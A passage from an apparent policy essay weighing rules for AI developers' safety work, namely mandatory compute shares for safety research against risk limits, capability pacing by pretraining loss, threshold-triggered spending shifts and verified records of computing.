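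As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies keep safety research private while auditors check its purpose and estimate how much it would improve the company's models. The regulator would adjust the minimum based on that estimate.

### Objections to a minimum

Developers can meet a minimum with spending that achieves nothing. A developer below the minimum could comply by repeating tests it already has, which is quicker than finding specialists to design better ones. If automated checks became ten times cheaper, a developer that spent its whole minimum on them would have to buy ten times as many. With 25 per cent of its compute, Anthropic could have run about 31 rounds of very intensive benchmark testing in six months, each covering 100 versions of a model with eight repeats and twentyfold token budgets. To avoid waste under a minimum that high, it would have needed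 to find plenty of other useful safety work.

A minimum also gives companies a reason to relabel existing work as evaluation. OpenAI worded its 20 per cent pledge more broadly in 2024, which showed how much a change of definition can matter. Checking random samples of projects would help, but only if the rules first define what counts as evaluation.

Safety research can also speed up AI progress. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that the 25 per cent of computing spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 per cent spent directly on capability research. Its plan leaves only 5 per cent for capability research, so this side effect would effectively double that share.

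In Gan's model, this side effect is the most important thing for a regulator to know about before fixing the shares. If the limit on lost services is 11.5 per cent and customers can use all the freed chips, a regulator who doesn't know about it could leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive would not reduce that worst case.

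### Requiring results instead

The alternative is to set a standard and let the developer spend whatever it takes to meet it. The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk if regulators can make one work. A company might meet the limit by using a safer but less efficient type of model, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, neither of which would count towards a spending minimum. But a risk limit relies on outside assessors' judgement, and companies would press them to report low risks. It might also do little to encourage long-term research that doesn't reduce risk soon.

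OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on how capable models may become before developers reach agreed milestones in understanding and monitoring them. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. For example, it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

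Limits of this kind would let developers move ahead only if they had good oversight. A developer that found a cheap and reliable way to monitor its models could proceed without wasting money to meet a quota. Someone would still have to decide whether the monitoring was good enough, and a bad test could lead to the wrong decision.

In a 2026 report, IFP, an American think tank, proposed requiring a change in spending only after AI research crossed a specified danger threshold. Governments would then encourage companies to move computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research into safety work or useful products. This would avoid imposing costs if the danger never appeared, but a company that crossed the threshold might have little time to build better tests.

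Lifland argues that almost any such rule still needs verified records of computing, because a regulator has to know whether a company has stopped the work it promised to stop. The tools and institutions for such verification are at an early stage. IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, more than eight times the maximum Congress set aside for it in 2024. It also wants CAISI and the industry to develop verification technology together and to arrange the construction of a data centre whose computing outsiders could fully verify.
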